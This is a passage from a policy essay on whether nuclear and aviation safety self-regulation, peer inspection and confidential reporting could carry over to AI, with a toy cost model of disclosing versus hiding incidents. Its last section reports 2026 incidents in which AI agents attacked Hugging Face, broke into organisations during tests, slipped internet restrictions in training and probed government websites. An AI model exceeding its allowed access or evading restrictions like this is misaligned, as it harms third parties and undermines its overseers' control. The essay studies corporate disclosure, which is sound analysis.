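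A better test of how far INPO depends on the regulator may be coming. Participants in a February 2026 discussion thought that developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence, and suggested that INPO could publicly support a strong regulator, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026). If the NRC weakens and plants stay as safe, that would suggest peer pressure is more powerful than it seemed at Peach Bottom.

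### Pilots who report themselves

In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed on its way to Washington. Flying's *ASRS* explains that the crash exposed that the industry had no common system for sharing information about safety incidents. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system. NASA runs it and has no power to take away a pilot's licence.

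Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else can send NASA a report of something that went wrong or nearly did. NASA's staff analyse it, remove anything that would identify the people involved, and publish what others can learn from it.

The FAA may not use the report as evidence to punish anyone. If it finds out about the mistake some other way, it will still waive the penalty, within limits that NASA sets out. The violation must have been accidental, and the FAA must not have found the person guilty of another in the previous five years. Flying adds that the person must report within ten days. Accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still on them.

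Self-interest motivates much of the reporting. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the pilots' association AOPA, says members often file to get the waiver. Boldmethod, a flight training company, puts the total at more than 1.5 million reports. That many reports show that people trust the system, but they don't show how many crashes it has prevented. People choose what to report, so a rise in reports about one kind of mistake could mean that the mistake has become more common or that people have become more honest about it.

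### The airline safety team

After two disastrous crashes in 1996, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). Regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. They study accident data and voluntary reports, agree on the worst dangers, and commit to changes that no rule requires.

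According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes a fall of that size to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's measures, but the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other work.

Flying was already getting safer nearly everywhere. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that passengers' risk of death worldwide fell by about half, from one death per 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 to one per 2.7 million in the following decade (MIT News). His figures for earlier decades, reported by Flight Safety Foundation, show that the risk also fell by about half between 1968–1977 and 1978–1987, long before the team existed. The American improvement looks faster than the worldwide one, which is consistent with the team having helped. But the two measures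 differ, and other countries may have copied American changes.

Fatal crashes are also so rare that a few can change the result. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team counts risk in planeloads, so a crash that kills everyone aboard counts as 1 and a crash that kills a tenth of those aboard counts as 0.1. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) puts the American total for those years at 13.9, so one more crash with no survivors would have raised it by about 7 per cent.

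American figures do not reflect what may be aviation's worst recent failure of cooperation. The FAA lets some employees of manufacturers approve technical work on its behalf, an arrangement the oil spill commission praised as a good way to share experts. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that the FAA had left too much of the checking to Boeing.

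The team also includes pilots' unions, which answer to neither the airlines nor the FAA and can strike, sue and talk to the press. The unions take part as partners, but they have the power that Fung and Wright thought partners needed.

### Why protection can produce more honesty than pressure

INPO and NASA's reporting system are both based on the idea that people admit more when they face milder consequences for doing so. A hypothetical example illustrates when this is true.

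Suppose a company discovers that its product has caused a minor incident that nobody else has noticed. Disclosing it would cost the company 20 in bad publicity and legal fees. Hiding it would cost nothing if nobody found out, but 60 if somebody did, because the company would then have to answer for the cover-up too. If r is the probability of discovery, hiding costs 60r on average, so disclosure is cheaper when r exceeds one third.

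Critics investigate companies, which raises r, but they also criticise companies that admit problems, which increases the loss from disclosure. If that loss rises to d, a company is better off disclosing only when r exceeds d/60.

| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Chance of discovery | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people are looking | 20 | 25% | 15 | Hide |
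| Critics investigate, and go fairly easy on companies that own up | 25 | 50% | 30 | Disclose |
| Critics investigate, and attack companies that own up | 40 | 50% | 30 | Hide |
| Few people are looking, but the law protects reports | 5 | 25% | 15 | Disclose |
| Almost nobody is looking, and the law protects reports | 5 | 5% | 3 | Hide |

Critics in the second and third rows are equally good at finding things out, but they get opposite results because they treat an honest company differently. The third group could also succeed by punishing cover-ups more harshly. If the penalty for a discovered cover-up were 90 instead of 60, the average penalty for hiding would be 45 and the company would disclose.

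Protected reporting lowers the threshold from one third to one twelfth, so it can work with much less scrutiny, though it still needs some, as the last row shows. INPO keeps the chance of detection high and the threshold low, because 20 experts at a plant for two weeks will probably notice a problem, and a utility that admits one to them avoids a public scandal.

Protection can also make a company less careful, a drawback its supporters tend to overlook. In the first row, the company hides an incident, which costs it 15 on average. With protected reporting, it reports the incident and loses only 5. Suppose a safety measure would prevent an incident that otherwise has an even chance of happening. The measure is worth 7.5 to the company without protection and 2.5 with it, so a company that would have paid 5 for the measure no longer will. NASA's system limits this problem by excluding accidents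 and deliberate violations. A scheme for AI would need similar limits, and someone who could make companies fix what they report.

### Six conditions, and whether AI meets them

Cohen and Rogers accused Fung and Wright of choosing only successful cases, and to avoid the same mistake this section also considers failures. Responsible Care's members had a shared reputation to protect after Bhopal, but the programme had no inspectors for its first 15 years and no real penalty. The oil spill commission gives the example of America's financial regulator, which in 2004 let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged those risks, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The banks had expertise and dealt with the regulator repeatedly, so those two conditions are evidently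 not enough for cooperation to work.

Six conditions seem to separate the better cases from the worse ones, although with so few cases nobody can say which are essential.

Most nuclear utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so a disaster at one brought the others bad publicity and no new customers. An AI developer could gain customers from a rival's disaster. Airlines also compete, but they cooperate on safety because a crash frightens every airline's passengers. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face led to demands for restrictions on the whole industry, so a disaster at one AI developer hurts the others politically more than commercially.

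**Visible failures.** An airline can't hide a crash, and a reactor's shutdown leaves a record. AI meets this condition only for some dangers. The owner of a hacked computer may notice the attack, but a developer might never learn that someone had stolen its model or that a model had deceived its testers.

**Repeated dealings.** A few developers release new models every few months, and the same institutes and evaluators test them. AI meets this condition better than it meets the others, as long as the companies keep inviting the testers back.

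Peer inspection is harder to arrange in AI than in nuclear power, because the outsiders who know most about a developer's work are its competitors' engineers, and the developer will not want them in the building. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models, but neither inspected the other's company. The oil spill commission expected the same problem in drilling, where companies also guard their technology and worry about antitrust law. Nuclear utilities used a small number of known designs and had less to hide from one another. Evaluators such as METR can partly replace peers, but there are few of them.

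Regulators in both industries have credible sanctions, since the NRC can close a nuclear plant and the FAA can ground an airline. No American agency has a comparable standing power over frontier AI models. The European Commission has such a power, but has had little time to show whether it will use it. AI also has no equivalent of the utilities' insurer, which made leaving INPO expensive.

California and Illinois protect some whistleblowers, but no neutral body collects confidential safety reports about AI as NASA does for aviation. After OpenAI's October dismissals, its staff have reason to doubt that talking to outsiders is safe. Anonymity would also be harder to provide than in aviation, because a pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, while a report about a swarm of agents at a leading developer could have come from only a handful of companies. A reporting body could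 still protect the employee who wrote the report, even if readers guessed the employer.

### How quickly AI companies owned up in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of candour. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Detailed reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, which it did not have to do, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public. In the terms of the invented example, the chance of discovery was close to one, so OpenAI's openness does not show what it would have done if nobody had noticed.

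Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so Anthropic may have disclosed some of the breaches more than three months after they happened. It may have found them only when it searched its records, or it may have known earlier and waited. The announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's. By then, journalists and officials had begun looking for similar cases, and a second company would be blamed less for coming forward, either of which would have made disclosure more attractive.

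OpenAI reported one incident faster in September. According to Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI had reported this by 25 September. But the Associated Press reported that around the same time, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer. That disclosure came weeks or longer after the probing.

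These are only the incidents that became public, and we can't tell from them how many others companies have kept quiet about. They fit the idea that developers disclose more readily when outsiders are already looking. The September training incident is the most encouraging because there is no sign that an outsider had found it first, though by then OpenAI had good reason to think that someone might.
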